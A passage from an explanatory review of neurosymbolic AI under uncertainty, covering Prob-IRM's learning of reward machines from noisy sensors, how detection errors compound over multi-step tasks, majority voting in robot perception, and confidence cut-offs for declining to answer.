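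Borys and Stepanova propose that a vision-language model should judge only simple facts, such as what one block is made of. The system would then pass the model's confidence through the learned rules to judge a whole tower. A person could then see which block was doubtful, which is harder if the model judges the tower in one step. They have not tested this proposal, since all the symbols in their experiments were correct. Errors would still add up. If the model is right about each of four blocks 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all four only 81% of the time.

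### Learned rules with noisy sensors

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* tests both learning rules with ILASP and using them. A reward machine is a diagram that tracks progress through a task. For "fetch coffee, then go to the office", it has one state for before the agent has coffee, another for after, and a final state for success. The paper's system, Prob-IRM, uses ILASP to learn the diagram from noisy records of earlier attempts. A neural network then chooses the agent's moves, so the diagram shows the task's structure but does not explain each move.

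The paper's first example shows why even a good sensor can leave a lot of doubt. The agent moves around a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the sensor would correctly detect coffee 198 times and raise 106 false alarms. A detection is therefore correct only 65% of the time.

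Prob-IRM handles this by keeping a probability for each state of the diagram. After one detection, it assigns 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to "no coffee yet". The neural network receives these probabilities and can, for example, learn to visit another coffee machine before going to the office.

Looking again helps only if the new reading is independent of the old one. If the agent stays on the same square and gets the same reading twice more, Prob-IRM raises the probability of having coffee from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new. The researchers saw little practical effect from this in their experiments. Azran and colleagues combine successive images in a similar way, so two readings of 0.8 become 0.94 even if the same glare affected both.

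In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required item was noisy, or the sensors for the first two when the order didn't matter. These experiments compared Prob-IRM with an agent that used a correct handmade diagram. On the two coffee tasks, Prob-IRM eventually did about as well as that agent, even when detections were right only 80% of the time. On a harder task, visiting four places in order, it succeeded consistently at 90% but did worse at 80%. An earlier ILASP-based method that ignored noise did well on these tasks with perfect sensors, but it did much worse with noisy ones and failed to learn the four-place task.

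Longer tasks were harder still. With sensors that were 80% accurate, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If five detections are each right 80% of the time, all five are right in only 33% of attempts. In this case, errors within single attempts also harmed learning, because too few successful attempts were recorded without detection errors.

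A simpler approach is to treat every detection above a fixed probability as true. When detections were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so ILASP had nothing to learn from.

In one test with several noisy sensors, the learned diagram did better than the correct, handmade one. At every step, there was a small chance that false detections would take the agent straight to the final state. With the handmade diagram, these chances added up until the attempt ended too early. The learned diagram slowed this buildup. An auditor who changed it to match the real task would have made the agent perform worse, unless someone also improved the sensors.

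Prob-IRM's agent always knows when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded, an advantage that many real systems lack. The researchers also replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, which had an average F1 of 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office. Both Prob-IRM and the agent with the handmade diagram fell short of the best possible performance, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse of the two.

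### Declining to answer

If a doubtful symbol could change the decision, the system can ask for another look or leave the decision to a person. The robot in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) asks a vision-language model the same question in five wordings and takes the majority answer. When the answers agree, it also asks whether the current view is good enough to rely on. If it isn't, the robot moves to another viewpoint.

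The vote does not help if a hidden object makes all five answers wrong. A new viewpoint is more likely to reveal the mistake, if the model detects that it needs one.

FFNSL could decline to answer when the network's confidence is low, but the cut-off is hard to choose. On the Captain America deck, even a cut-off of 0.95 would have let through nearly all of the softmax network's mistakes. EDL-GEN had the opposite problem with ordinary photographs of crops. It classified 83% of them correctly, but 58% of its predictions had a confidence below 0.25. A cut-off at that level would have rejected correct predictions for at least 41% of all the photographs.
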